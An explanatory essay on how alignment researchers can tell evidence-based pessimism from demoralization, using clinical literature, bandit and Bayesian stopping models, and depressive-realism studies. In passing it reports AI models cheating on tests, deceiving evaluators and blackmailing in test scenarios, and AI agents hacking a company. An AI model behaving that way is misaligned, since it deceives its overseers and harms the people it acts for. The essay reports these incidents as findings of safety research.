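# Distinguishing justified pessimism about alignment research from demoralization

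## What is judged, and what can distort the judgment

Alignment research is work on making AI systems, including systems more capable than people, pursue the goals their developers intend. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), chief scientist of the AI company OpenAI, describes two main families of method. Developers can reward a model during training when its actions fit a written specification of good behaviour, or they can choose training texts from which the model picks up good conduct. Researchers also try to check the result, for example by reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. The field is preparadigmatic, meaning its members do not yet agree on its central problems, methods or standards of success, or even on its aim. In *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) separate three ideals that share the name: AI that does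 its tasks reliably, AI that does not worsen social ills, and AI that does not take control away from people. These ideals can conflict. For example, reducing a model's factual errors makes it more reliable, but people who fear a takeover may object because it also makes the model more capable.

Some alignment researchers reach a futility judgment, the belief that further work on a project, an agenda (a research programme that follows one theory of how to make AI safe, usually for years) or the whole field will not achieve its aim. This judgment is justified pessimism when the available evidence about the work supports it, whatever the researcher's mood. It can also come from demoralization, a loss of hope and of confidence in one's ability to cope, without any new evidence about the work.

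Pessimism can be justified and still turn out to be wrong. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Leike, who leads alignment research at the AI company Anthropic, recalls growing nervous in 2025, when new models from several companies were cheating on tests and deceiving evaluators. Leike wrote an internal memo about this, but later models behaved much better, and by Leike's account the memo aged badly. The worry had evidence behind it at the time, but it was wrong, at least about the next few models.

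### What "futile" can mean

A researcher who calls the work futile may mean that this project will fail, that this agenda cannot work, that the field will not succeed in time, or that their own contribution makes no difference. Each of these claims has to be judged on different evidence.

Judging whether a project will fail is mostly a matter of looking at its own results and whether other teams can reproduce them. Leike's team spent a good part of 2025 on methods for supervising AI on "hard fuzzy tasks", where nobody can reliably mark the answer, and made little progress. The team does not know why, but its best guess is that the tasks for which it had marked answers do not benefit from extended reasoning. If so, the problem was the choice of test tasks, and the method itself may be sound. Over roughly the same period, the team worked on test scenarios in which models act against the people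 they work for, for instance by blackmail, and reduced the rate of this behavior to almost zero with fairly simple additions to the training data. A colleague who had seen only one of these efforts would have had a poor idea of how the other was going.

A theoretical argument can rule out a research agenda without further experiments. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) collects relevant results from the theory of computation. Deciding whether a system has some non-trivial alignment property across all its possible inputs is NP-hard for simple feed-forward networks, which means that no efficient general method is known or likely to exist. For architectures that can carry out any computation, the problem is undecidable, so no procedure can always give the answer. A finite number of observations also can't certify the property over an unlimited range of inputs.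 If these results apply to an agenda that aims for a general certificate of alignment, there is strong reason to doubt it can succeed, whatever the morale of its researchers. But the results concern the worst case. Großmann grants that restricted systems and narrow properties may be easy to verify, and still regards alignment as an important form of risk control. The results therefore don't rule out an agenda that tries to make failures rarer or catch them earlier.

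The other evidence about an agenda is its record, which is harder to interpret. *Have we already lost*, an early 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, reviews the ambitious technical agendas of 2024, including mechanistic interpretability (working out what computations a network performs internally), and finds that none has had a major success. Two years without a major success is what one would expect both from an agenda that cannot work and from one that needs ten years.

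"The field will not succeed in time" is a claim about how fast alignment is progressing relative to AI capability. Leike's evidence on alignment comes from automated audits, in which one model tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third judges the transcript. Anthropic's models from September and November 2025 did much better than those from May. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) agrees that more capable models have also been better aligned, but argues that the improvement falls short of what the rising stakes require. Leike says that researchers are still working "on easy mode", because they can read and understand what today's models produce. In September 2026, after an incident in which AI agents hacked the company Hugging Face, Pachocki wrote that progress in alignment might not sufficiently outpace progress in general intelligence, and that no lab had solved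 alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Within about eighteen months, the evidence went from alarming to encouraging and part of the way back, so a researcher who reached a conclusion during that period and has not revisited it is relying on evidence about older models.

The last claim is about how much difference one particular person makes, and it can be true even if the field is doing well. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit an AI safety job because there was "no point" in more speculative alignment work. Garriga-Alonso expects current methods to be enough, so this judgment of futility rests on optimism. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, instead holds that the risk depends heavily on how hard people try, in which case one more capable worker makes some difference.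 The field is small enough to make that plausible. *Mental health challenges in the AI safety ecosystem* cites a 2025 estimate of about 1,100 full-time posts at organisations that describe themselves as working on AI safety, though this is probably too low by a few thousand. A person's impact also depends on where they work. One reader of *Have we already lost* pointed out that many of the behaviours worth studying do not occur in small models, and that the big labs publish late or not at all, so an outsider may spend months on a finding that somebody inside already has.

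None of these claims means that the work is not worth doing. A 5% chance of preventing a catastrophe can justify a career, even though the most likely outcome is failure. *Burnout, depression, and AI safety*, an essay of advice for people in the field, observes that people still find such odds hard to live with. People also make the opposite mistake. *You're allowed to care about things besides AI safety* describes a researcher who was fairly sure that alignment would be solved anyway, and whose colleagues kept replying that even a 1% chance of disaster was reason to carry on. They had a point, but a hundredfold fall in the importance of the work is still a reason to reconsider it.

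A failed experiment is evidence that the project will fail, but only weak evidence about the agenda. It falls well short of showing that the field is doomed. People draw that conclusion on bad days, when their mood can distort their judgment.

### Demoralization, burnout and depression

The psychiatrist Jerome Frank brought the term demoralization into medicine to describe the state in which people seek psychotherapy. Clarke and Kissane (2002), in *Demoralization*, reviewed the work that followed. They start from Frank's account of a persistent inability to cope, with helplessness, hopelessness, meaninglessness and lowered self-esteem, and single out "subjective incompetence" as what distinguishes demoralization from depression. De Figueiredo (2026), in *The Demoralization Construct in Clinical Practice and Research*, explains subjective incompetence as people's perception that they cannot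 do what a stressful situation requires. He warns that untreated demoralization may escalate into a sense of failure, irrelevance or futility.

In this literature, depression is marked by anhedonia, the loss of interest and pleasure, and a depressed person has less will to act even with a solution in view. A demoralized person still wants to act but does not know how. A demoralized researcher would gladly run the next experiment if any experiment seemed worth running. According to *Depressive Spectrum Disorders in Cancer*, depressed patients perceive the source of their distress within themselves, while demoralized patients perceive it outside. Demoralization is therefore easier to mistake for a judgment about alignment, because "the situation is hopeless" sounds like a finding about the field in a way that "I am useless" does not.

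The clinical picture of demoralization comes largely from hospitals, so applying it to alignment researchers is an extrapolation. Hua and Bhatarasakoon (2024), in *Demoralization*, analysed 106 articles, of which 48 dealt with cancer patients, ten with the general population and two with clinical staff. They found that the concept's boundaries are still unclear and that it is still disputed whether demoralization is a disorder or a normal reaction to overwhelming circumstances. The World Health Organization's classification of diseases includes it as a diagnosis, but the American psychiatric manual, the DSM, does not.

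Burnout is a response to lasting strain at work. Maslach and Leiter (2016), in *Understanding the burnout experience*, give it three dimensions: exhaustion, cynicism or detachment from the job, and a sense of ineffectiveness and lack of accomplishment. Burnout is specific to the job, whereas depression affects all of a person's life, although critics have argued that at high levels the two are indistinguishable. Maslach and Leiter disagree, but accept that the two are linked. In one study they cite, depression scores correlated at 0.37 with exhaustion and 0.47 with cynicism, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. A Finnish study that followed people over time found that burnout and depression each predicted the other later on.

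Burnout overlaps with demoralization by definition, since Maslach and Leiter note that researchers have also described its ineffectiveness dimension as low morale and an inability to cope. The questionnaires for both pose a harder problem, because their items don't measure whether a person's doubts about her work are correct. *The Impact of Career Plateau on Job Burnout in the COVID-19 Pandemic* quotes a cynicism item from the general version of the standard burnout survey: "I doubt the significance of my work." The scale in *The Use of Demoralization Scale in Italian Kidney Transplant Recipients* covers whether people see much value in what they can offer others and take pride in their accomplishments. If a rested, cheerful researcher has just read a sound proof that her method cannot work and answers such items honestly, she will score worse than she did before reading it.

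Items on exhaustion, such as feeling used up at the end of a working day, do not have this defect because they do not concern the value of the work. But the absence of exhaustion does not show that a researcher who doubts the work is judging clearly. According to Maslach and Leiter, people who are high on cynicism alone resemble full burnout cases more closely than people who are only exhausted.

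### Four combinations

Whether the work is futile and whether the researcher is demoralized are separate questions, which leaves four possible cases.

| | Researcher not demoralized | Researcher demoralized |
|---|---|---|
| **Work worthwhile** | Carries on, with good reason | May abandon good work |
| **Work futile** | May stop early, or may carry on for years because nothing prompts a doubt | Is right about the work and unwell too |

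The case in the bottom right-hand corner causes the most confusion. A person's judgment can be sound while their mood is low, and the judgment can cause the mood, but people tend to treat the two as rival explanations. *Burnout, depression, and AI safety* argues that burnout in this field usually comes from a lack of hope and seldom from overwork, and describes people who took weeks or months off and came back to the same problem. These are one person's impressions and nobody has counted the cases, but the mechanism is believable. Where it operates, people who dismiss the judgment because of the mood have cause and effect backwards. The essay therefore first advises people to assess their work, and to stop if it is too unlikely to help.

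Demoralization and a failing project can also occur together for other reasons. A bereavement can demoralize someone whose project happens to be failing for technical reasons. A single event can also cause both, as when a lab withdraws a team's computing budget, the project stalls, and its members wear themselves out trying to save it. Therapy may restore the person but will not rescue the project, and leaving a hopeless project may help the person more than therapy would. Telling cause from symptom takes further checks, such as whether the person is also gloomy about plans outside AI safety.

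### Where a belief comes from

A belief that began in exhaustion can be true, and rejecting it because of its origin would be the genetic fallacy. But a belief's origin does affect how much one should trust it, just as a clock stopped at twelve is no evidence of the time, even when it happens to be noon.

How much this matters depends on whether the tired person offers an argument or only a feeling. Others can check an argument, and once they have, the author's state no longer matters. Großmann's case against general certificates, for example, depends entirely on the theorems. If the person has only a feeling that the work is futile, there are no steps to inspect, and one can only ask how often that feeling arises when the work is futile and how often when it is not. The first frequency divided by the second is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable an observation is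 if a claim is true than if it is false. To update a belief, one multiplies its odds by this ratio.

Exhaustion can make a feeling of futility weaker evidence that the work is futile, as an example with invented numbers shows. A researcher starts out thinking it 40% likely that the work is futile, which is odds of 40 to 60, or 0.67. Suppose that, in rested people, a feeling of futility arises in 80% of futile projects and 20% of worthwhile ones. The feeling is then 4 times as likely if the work is futile, so it raises the odds to 2.67 and the probability to 73%. Now suppose that the researcher is exhausted, and that in exhausted people the feeling arises in 90% of futile projects and 75% of worthwhile ones. It is then only 1.2 times as likely if the work is futile, so it raises the odds to 0.8 and the probability to 44%. The exhausted researcher should therefore raise the estimate by 4 points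 instead of 33, even if the feeling is just as strong or stronger.

When someone is exhausted, a feeling of futility is very weak evidence that their project is futile, but it still raises the estimate slightly rather than lowering it. This calculation assumes that exhaustion is equally common on good and bad projects, which may not be true if hopeless work wears people out. Suppose 60% of futile projects exhaust their staff, compared with 40% of worthwhile ones. Exhaustion alone then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and raises the estimate from 40% to 50%, and the feeling of futility raises it further to 55%. Experiments would be needed to measure how much mood actually shifts such frequencies.

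The same arithmetic applies to confidence. A rested researcher who does not have the feeling can be reassured, because with the first set of figures the probability of futility falls from 40% to 14%. An enthusiast's lack of doubt is weaker evidence. If an enthusiast would have doubts about only 10% of futile projects and 5% of worthwhile ones, having none lowers the probability only from 40% to 39%.

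Researchers might fail to doubt their work for many reasons. Their salary and reputation can depend on it, and so can how they explain the last five years of their lives. *Have we already lost* estimates that Anthropic now employs most of the field's talent, weighted by skill, and lists motivated thinking for profit or status among the ways such a company could go wrong. Garriga-Alonso's *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* raises a different suspicion, that people who work on a problem have an incentive to make it look bigger because it keeps them important and employed. That incentive favours both pessimism about the problem and confidence in one's own usefulness.

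Some remedies for hopelessness can also distort the judgment. *Burnout, depression, and AI safety* suggests spending a few minutes each day picturing scenarios in which one's plan works, and seeking out hopeful company. This may well lift a researcher's mood, and being able to function will help them assess the work. But the exercise would produce hope about a doomed project as readily as about a good one, so that hope is little evidence that the project is good (its likelihood ratio is close to 1).

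## Models of how long to continue without results

Researchers who doubt their work can often point to years of effort without results. How much this should lower their hopes, and when it justifies stopping, depends on quantities that have nothing to do with mood. Economists and statisticians have models of this problem that are simple enough to work through by hand.

### Trying new options or keeping to known ones

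The explore–exploit problem is the choice between continuing with a known option and trying others that may be better. Its standard model is the bandit, named after the slot machine. A player faces several levers, called arms, with unknown payoffs, and learns about an arm only by spending a turn on it.

Suppose a researcher has ten years left to work. Routine work yields 1 unit of value a year for certain. A new agenda has a 40% chance of yielding 2 units a year and a 60% chance of yielding nothing, and one year's work would show which. That first year is worth only 0.8 units on average, less than a routine year. But the researcher then has a 40% chance of nine years at 2 units and a 60% chance of returning to routine work for nine years at 1 unit, so the plan is worth 13.4 units on average, against 10 for routine work throughout. With only one year left, the new agenda would be the worse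 choice, because there would be no time to use the answer.

With many arms, the calculations soon become unmanageable. In the 1970s the statistician John Gittins showed that a player can score each arm separately and always pull the one with the highest score. This score, now called the Gittins index, is the guaranteed yearly income that would be as attractive as pulling the arm with the option of switching to that income later. An uncertain arm has an index above its average payoff because the player can drop it if it turns out badly. So a researcher who thinks an agenda will probably yield less than their present work may still have reason to try it. However, the theorem requires that an arm stay the same while nobody pulls it, and alignment agendas change whenever another team works on them or a new AI model comes out.

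### Silence as evidence

*Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2005) describes the bandit model that fits research best, though its own examples are drug trials and drilling for oil. The player chooses between a safe arm with a known payoff and a risky arm that is either good or bad. A good risky arm pays out at random moments, λ times a year on average, and a bad one never does. Until the first payout, the player's only evidence about the risky arm is the lack of payouts.

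For a research project, λ is the rate at which it would produce breakthroughs if the approach were sound. A λ of 0.2 means an average wait of five years, and a λ of 1 an average wait of one year. If the project is good, the probability of hearing nothing for t years is e^(−λt). If it is bad, silence is certain. Starting from a belief p0 that the project is good, Bayes' rule gives the belief after t silent years:

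p(t) = p0·e^(−λt) / (p0·e^(−λt) + 1 − p0)

Going t years without results multiplies the odds that the project is good by e^(−λt), the likelihood ratio for that evidence. The table shows how this probability changes for a researcher who starts at 30%.

| Years without a breakthrough | Belief if λ = 0.2 | Belief if λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 26% | 14% |
| 3 | 19% | 2% |
| 5 | 14% | 0.3% |
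| 10 | 5% | 0.002% |

Three years without results nearly rule out a project in a field with fast feedback, but they leave most of the original hope intact where feedback is slow. Two colleagues can therefore look at the same three years, put the chance that the project is sound at 19% and 2%, and both be reasoning well, because they assume different values of λ, the yearly rate at which a sound project produces results. Low mood could distort this assumption unnoticed. Someone who feels after a single year that a sound project "should have worked by now" is assuming a λ of 1 or more, perhaps without having asked how long sound projects of this kind usually take.

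Other teams' lack of results is also evidence. Keller and colleagues model several players working on risky arms that are either all good or all bad, where everyone sees everyone's results. Without a success, how far the belief that the arms are good falls depends on total effort, so five teams failing for one year is as discouraging as one team failing for five. This holds only if the teams would have announced a success and their attempts are independent. Five teams that fail while sharing one mistaken assumption provide much less evidence than five independent failures, and a lab that publishes late may already have results it hasn't announced.

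### The point at which to stop

Whether to stop depends on the stakes as well as the belief. Let V be the value of a breakthrough and c the value of the next best use of a year. Over a short time dt, a researcher with belief p has a probability pλ·dt of a breakthrough, so the work brings in pλV·dt on average and costs c·dt. It pays for itself as long as pλV is greater than c, which puts the stopping point at

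p = c/(λV)

Once the next month's work is not worth doing, the researcher should stop rather than continue in case something encouraging turns up. In this version of the model, the only encouraging news is the breakthrough itself, and V already includes everything a breakthrough is worth. Another month without one can only lower p further, so no later month's work will be worth doing either.

If V = 50 and c = 1, a breakthrough is worth fifty years of the alternative. The cut-off is then a 10% belief that the project is good at λ = 0.2, and a 2% belief at λ = 1. The researcher reaches the cut-off when the starting odds times e^(−λt) equal the odds at the cut-off. Starting from 30%, this takes about 6.7 years at λ = 0.2 and 3.0 years at λ = 1. The researcher should therefore continue for longer in the slower field, despite giving up at a higher belief there. The cut-off is higher because a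 year's work on a good but slow project is less likely to pay off, so the project has to look more promising to be worth the year.

An enthusiast can always explain a lack of results by saying that such work takes decades, but that defence requires a V much larger than 50. At λ = 0.02, ten years without results lower the belief that the project is good only from 30% to 26%. With V = 50, however, the cut-off at that λ is 100%, so the project would not have been worth starting even for someone certain that it was good.

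People in alignment set V very high because the work might help prevent a catastrophe. With V = 5,000 and everything else as before, the cut-off at λ = 0.2 falls to 0.1% and the researcher continues for about thirty years. Used this way, the rule would justify almost any project, but it wrongly leaves c at 1. For most alignment researchers, the next best use of a year is another alignment project that might help prevent the same catastrophe, so c rises with V and their ratio may hardly change. High stakes are therefore a reason to work on the problem, but not a reason to choose one agenda over another.

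Tired people confuse the claim that they should leave with the claim that the work is futile, but the value of c affects only the first. If the alternative is worth 2 units a year, the researcher should stop after 2.7 years instead of 6.7. Rest, or a job that does not make the researcher ill, may well be worth that much. Leaving is then the right decision, even though the researcher's belief in the project is still at 20% and nobody has shown that the work is futile.

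A researcher who stops at the right time will still abandon some good projects. At λ = 0.2, 26% of good projects will have produced nothing by the time the researcher gives up at 6.7 years. At λ = 1 the share is 5%. Keller and colleagues note that this also happens in their own solution, and find that such mistakes become rarer when the safe alternative is worth less or the players are more patient. So a later success by somebody else does not prove that the person who left judged badly.

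### Breakthroughs that open the way to more

The cut-off c/(λV) treats a breakthrough as a single prize, like a proof. In the version that Keller and colleagues solve, a good arm goes on paying after its first success. For a single player their cut-off is

p = μs / ((μ + 1)(g − s) + μs)

Here s is the yearly payoff of the safe arm, g is the average yearly payoff of a good risky arm, and μ is the rate at which the player discounts future payoffs, divided by λ. In the notation used above, s is c and g is λV. A player who looked only at the next moment would stop when the probability that the risky arm is good fell to s/g, which is again c/(λV). A player who looks ahead continues longer, because a first success also shows that the risky arm is good and can produce more successes.

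If success would start a productive line of work rather than produce one useful result, the cut-off falls from 10% to 2.2% and the time to reach it rises from 6.7 to 14.8 years, with λ = 0.2 and a discount rate of 5% a year as before. A researcher would need to know which kind of success to expect before deciding that an agenda has had long enough. Two people can disagree about that too without either being demoralized.

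When several teams share their results, each has a reason to let the others do the searching. With the figures just given, ten teams would do best as a group if they spent about 25 team-years before all giving up. Keller and colleagues show that if each team considers only its own payoff, then in the equilibrium where all teams behave alike, they spend in total only what a single team would have spent alone, here 14.8 team-years. A field can thus abandon an agenda too early even if nobody in it is gloomy and everyone has the same accurate beliefs, because teams can stop in the expectation that others will find the answer, which is unrelated to whether the work would succeed.

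### Working against a deadline

Many alignment researchers expect a date after which a breakthrough would come too late, for instance because AI systems will by then be too capable for people to correct. The chance of a breakthrough within T years is the belief that the project is good times the chance that a good project delivers in that time:

p·(1 − e^(−λT))

After three years without results at λ = 0.2, the probability that the project is sound is 19%. A sound project has a 55% chance of delivering within the next four years, so the chance of a breakthrough in that time is about 10%. These figures support a researcher who says "this will probably not work in time", but not one who says "this cannot work", since there is still about a one-in-five chance that the approach is sound. The two statements call for different responses, because more people or slower AI development would help a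 sound project that is short of time but not an unsound one.

A project that will probably fail can still be worth continuing. A 10% chance of achieving something worth 50 before the deadline is worth about 5, while four years of the alternative are worth at most 4, so the project remains slightly the better choice. Repeated payoffs no longer justify extra patience, because the deadline leaves little time to collect the later ones. If a breakthrough needs two years of development before anyone can use it, the search must succeed at least two years before the deadline, and the chance drops from 10% to 6%.

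The deadline is a guess, and putting the average deadline into the formula overestimates the chance of success, because later years add less to that chance than early ones. Suppose the deadline is equally likely to be two years away or ten. The chance of success is then 6% in one case and 16% in the other, or about 11% overall, whereas the formula gives 13% for the average deadline of six years.

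### When nobody knows the rate

All these figures assume that the researcher knows λ. In a preparadigmatic field nobody does, so years without results are evidence about the rate as well as about the project. Suppose a researcher again starts at 30%, but thinks that a good project is equally likely to have a λ of 0.2 or of 1. After three years without results, the belief falls to 11%, and the slower rate accounts for more than nine-tenths of that 11%. With V = 50 and c = 1, this researcher should stop after about 4.2 years, which is between the stopping times for a known λ of 1 and a known λ of 0.2.

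For some problems, people cannot even name two candidate rates. Owen Cotton-Barratt, in an essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, considers problems whose difficulty is uncertain by orders of magnitude, such as fusion power or a written description of human values. By his rough test, a problem belongs in this group if no tenfold range has more than a 30% chance of containing its true difficulty. For such problems, he suggests treating each doubling of total effort as about equally likely to bring success. If a problem will take between 10 and 10,000 researcher-years to solve, each doubling within that range has about a 10% chance of success, as judged before the work begins.

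On this view, the chance of success falls much more slowly. After z units of unsuccessful work, the chance that one more unit succeeds is roughly proportional to 1/z. Between the tenth and the twentieth year without success, that chance falls by about half, whereas in the breakthrough model with λ fixed at 0.2 it falls to a seventh. A researcher who doesn't know how hard the problem is therefore has less reason to despair after a long run of failure than one who knew what to expect. But Cotton-Barratt points out that one common form of his model assumes that the problem has a solution. Anyone who suspects that it has none must add that possibility separately, and continued failure will then slowly make it more likely. He also warns that researchers usually know more than that they have not succeeded. For example, they may be able to see that no solution is coming this month.

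Real projects also produce partial results, which the breakthrough model leaves out. In *Strategic Experimentation with Poisson Bandits*, Keller and Rady study arms that produce successes at either a high or a low rate, so a single success no longer settles which kind of arm it is. Suppose that a sound agenda yields an average of two publishable findings a year and an unsound one still yields one, because able people usually find something to publish. A team that starts out 30% confident that its agenda is sound should lower that to 15% if it has three findings after three years, and raise it to 58% if it has six. Four findings or fewer should lower its confidence, and five or more should raise it. On these figures, three papers in three years are evidence against the agenda, though a cheerful team would probably count them as progress.

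If unsound agendas yield findings as often as sound ones, only the content of the findings, not their number, can help tell the two apart. A negative result can also have value that the model leaves out, since showing why a method fails may save other teams from trying it.

### When the rate changes

Mathematics in 2026 is the clearest recent example of a change in the rate of discovery. For *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, Bergal collected notable conjectures from Wikipedia and checked in 2020 which of them mathematicians had settled. The waiting times fitted a constant rate with a half-life of 117 years, or about a 0.6% chance of resolution per year. Bergal notes that the sample is unusual, because conjectures may be famous for being hard, and people may remember an old one better if somebody solved it. AI systems then became very good at finding proofs. *Quantifying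 the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) describes how AI systems, or people with heavy AI assistance, solved dozens of open problems within a few months, which has no precedent in the history of science. The Riemann hypothesis was also resolved in November 2026, after more than 160 years.

In 2020, a mathematician had good evidence for predicting that a given famous conjecture would probably stay open for another thirty years, since at Bergal's rate the chance of a solution in that time was about 16%. But for many conjectures the prediction was wrong, because it assumed that the future rate would be like the past one.

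The breakthrough model can handle a changing rate if λt becomes the sum of each year's λ. A century at 0.6% a year adds up to about 0.6, the same as three years at λ = 0.2. So a hundred years of failure on a conjecture were never strong evidence that it was out of reach, even if they made it look hopeless. A rise in λ also lowers the cut-off. Suppose that after three years without a breakthrough at λ = 0.2, with the belief at 19%, better tools raise λ to 1. The belief stays at 19%, but the cut-off drops from 10% to 2%, so the project is worth continuing for up to another 2.4 years. Even a researcher who had rightly given up at 10% now has reason to come back for up to 1.7 years. But each year without a breakthrough now lowers the belief more. The first takes it from 19% to 8%, compared with 16% at the old rate.

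Anyone who expects such a rise can also put the project aside until the tools arrive, instead of continuing or quitting. Waiting is better suited to problems without a deadline.

How much of this carries over to alignment depends first on how easily anyone can check an answer. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 that it had put to its model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that most of the results took about three hours of ordinary computing each, and that 42% came with a complete certificate in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. When a machine can reject wrong answers with almost no effort, a system can fail many times without much loss. Some alignment work is like this, such as proving a property of a small network or searching for inputs that make a model misbehave. But nobody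 has an easy test for the central question of whether a system more capable than its examiners is pursuing the goals they intended. There was also no reliable way to grade answers to the "hard fuzzy tasks" on which Leike's team made little progress.

Easy checking is not enough by itself to speed up discovery, though. *Q* (2026), an August note on public data about the pace of discovery, found a sharp acceleration in software security. For example, disclosed vulnerabilities in the encryption library OpenSSL rose from 6 in all of 2025 to 39 by early August 2026. The note found some acceleration in mathematics, but it came out before the largest results. It found no clear change in optimization. The chess engine Stockfish kept gaining about 50 rating points a year, and in a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, AI systems had contributed only a small share of the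 overall gains. These tasks have exact scores, so something other than checking must have limited progress. *Q* lists possible causes, including how much money people spend on each kind of search and how much the AI companies keep private. Both could apply to alignment, where much of the work happens inside those companies.

AI tools that speed up alignment research may also speed up progress in AI itself. In the deadline formula, only the product of λ and T matters, so if the tools double λ from 0.2 to 0.4 but cut the time left from four years to two, the chance of a breakthrough in time stays at 10%. The maths results justify more hope for alignment only to the extent that the tools speed it up more than they shorten the deadline. Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that nobody has measured how productive safety research is. A researcher whose pessimism rests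 on how slowly the field moved before 2026 should at least ask whether that rate still applies.

### Past effort

A sunk cost is time, money or effort already spent that no later choice can recover. The cut-off c/(λV) contains no term for sunk costs. The years already spent on an agenda affect the decision only as evidence, through the belief p, because they are gone whether the researcher continues or stops. Two researchers with the same beliefs, skills and options should therefore make the same choice, even if one has worked on the agenda for ten years and the other started last week. Experiments suggest that people often let sunk costs influence such choices.

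In the breakthrough model, past effort without results is a reason to stop, since each year without results lowers p. In other projects, past effort can be a reason to continue because it reduces the work left. Suppose a team is building a set of tests that will be worth 3 units and takes five years of steady work, each costing 1 unit. Starting was a mistake, because the total cost exceeds the value. But after four years, finishing costs only 1 more unit and brings in 3, so the team should finish. An outsider may think the team is continuing only because of what it has already spent, when it is close to finishing. The decision to continue therefore depends largely on whether the work builds toward a known finish or requires an idea that may never come. Alignment projects often mix the two. A team can complete four-fifths of its software and be no nearer to knowing whether the method works.

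McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010), in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?*, argue that it is rational in a broad range of situations to let past spending influence a decision, because of the information it carries, its effect on a person's reputation, and limits on money and time. All three reasons plausibly apply to research. Years on an agenda may have given a researcher skills that raise her personal λ from 0.1 to 0.2, which with V = 50 and c = 1 lowers her cut-off from 20% to 10%. A funder may hesitate to back somebody who has dropped two projects halfway. And if retraining for another agenda takes two years and the deadline is four years away, the alternative is worth less than when she began, so c has fallen.

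In each of these cases, past effort matters only because it has changed something about the future, and a researcher who cites it should be able to say what changed. "I have put six years into this" is not a reason to continue unless she can add, for instance, that she can now run in a week an experiment that would take a newcomer a year.

*Mnemonomics* (2011) accepts that rational agents with unlimited capacity to process information would ignore sunk costs, and attributes the usual sunk-cost bias to limited memory. A person who has forgotten why she began a project can infer from the size of her investment that she once had good reasons. This inference has some appeal for a demoralized researcher, since she may have been rested and well informed when she chose her agenda. But it shows only that the project looked good at the time. She still has to update that judgment on the lack of results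 since then, and she would learn more about her original reasons from notes she made at the time than from the number of years she has invested.

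## Experiments on low mood, exhaustion and judgment

A good choice of when to stop a project depends on good estimates of how likely the project is to be sound and how quickly a sound project would deliver. Low mood could make both estimates too pessimistic. But many psychologists have taught for decades that depressed people see their situation more accurately than cheerful people do. If they are right, a gloomy researcher's judgment of the work deserves extra weight.

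### Judging one's own control

The claim goes back to experiments that the psychologists Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson published in 1979. They sat students, some depressed and some not, in front of a button and a green light. On each trial a student could press the button or leave it alone, and the light then came on or stayed dark. Afterwards the students estimated how much control they had over the light. The correct answer is the difference between two frequencies:

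ΔP = P(light | press) − P(light | no press)

If the light comes on in 75% of trials whether or not students press the button, ΔP is zero and pressing gives them no control over the light. In all four experiments, the depressed students' estimates of their control were surprisingly accurate. The other students overestimated their control over a light they could not influence when it came on often or when they wanted it to come on. They underestimated their control when they had some but disliked the outcome. Psychologists call the depressed students' apparent advantage depressive realism.

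The effect shrank as studies accumulated. In 2012 Moore and Fresco pooled 75 studies with 7,305 participants and found that the average judgments of depressed and non-depressed people differed by 0.07 standard deviations (d = −0.07). With that difference, a randomly chosen depressed person would give a less optimistic judgment than a randomly chosen non-depressed person about 52 times in 100. Both groups were too optimistic on average. In judgments of control, the two groups overestimated by nearly the same amount, 0.53 for depressed people and 0.60 for others, according to Moore and Fresco's figures as quoted by Venkatesh, Moulds and Mitchell in *Testing for Depressive Realism in a Clinically Depressed Sample* (2018).

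Venkatesh and colleagues tried to create the conditions in which the effect should be strongest. One theory is that people without depression count the dark pauses between trials as times when they did not press and the light stayed off. Suppose someone presses on 20 of 40 trials, and the light comes on 15 times with a press and 15 times without. The light comes on 75% of the time either way, so the person has no control. But if 40 dark pauses also count as "no press", the light seems to come on only 25% of the time without a press, and ΔP appears to be 0.5. According to the theory, depressed people brood during the pauses and so don't count them. The team therefore used pauses of 15 seconds and had half the participants brood on their feelings beforehand. The 28 clinically depressed participants still judged their control no more accurately than the 39 others, and brooding made no difference.

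A larger test also failed to find the effect. For *Sadder ≠ Wiser* (2022), Dev, Moore and colleagues registered their study in advance and gave a version of the task to 246 online workers and 134 students. SciTechDaily reports that online workers with more depressive symptoms overestimated their control, the reverse of the 1979 result, though anxiety may explain this. Among the students, depression made little difference. Depressive symptoms were also unrelated to how much people overestimated their scores on an intelligence test.

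Alloy does not accept this as a refutation. In Jordan News' *Sadder but wiser?* she objects that the team repeated only the second of her four experiments, which had the weakest results, and measured depression before the day of the test, so moods may have changed in between. The non-depressed participants also showed no illusion of control, so the replication could not test whether depressed people are less prone to it. These are fair objections to one replication, but they do not explain why the effect is so small in the pooled studies. Alloy herself says that depressive realism appears only under certain conditions, and that it is wrong to call depressed people more accurate in general.

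Where the effect does appear, it may have little to do with judgment. Blanco, Matute and Vadillo (2009), in *Depressive Realism*, propose that depressed people press less often. If a light comes on in 75% of trials whether or not anyone presses, somebody who presses on 36 of 40 trials will see the light follow a press 27 times and will have only four trials that show what happens without one. Somebody who presses on half the trials will see the light 15 times with a press and 15 times without. The less active person gets better evidence about whether pressing matters, without being any better at interpreting it. *Depressive realism and clinical depression* similarly concludes that when patients with major depression looked accurate, it was largely because they applied the wrong rule to less accurate information.

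An energetic alignment team is in much the same position as the person who presses nearly every time. It works hard and the next models behave better, but it has little record of what would have happened without its work, so it may easily credit itself with an improvement that had other causes. A demoralized colleague who has stopped running experiments will avoid that mistake, but will also miss any effect the work does have.

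### Helplessness

Alloy and Abramson were testing learned-helplessness theory's prediction that depressed people underestimate their control. The theory came from experiments on dogs by Steven Maier and Martin Seligman in the 1960s. Some dogs could end a series of electric shocks by pressing a panel. Others received the same shocks but could do nothing to stop them. The dogs were later put in a box where they could escape shocks by jumping a barrier, but most of the second group stayed and endured them. Maier and Seligman concluded that these dogs had learned that their actions had no effect and expected the same in the box, where it was false.

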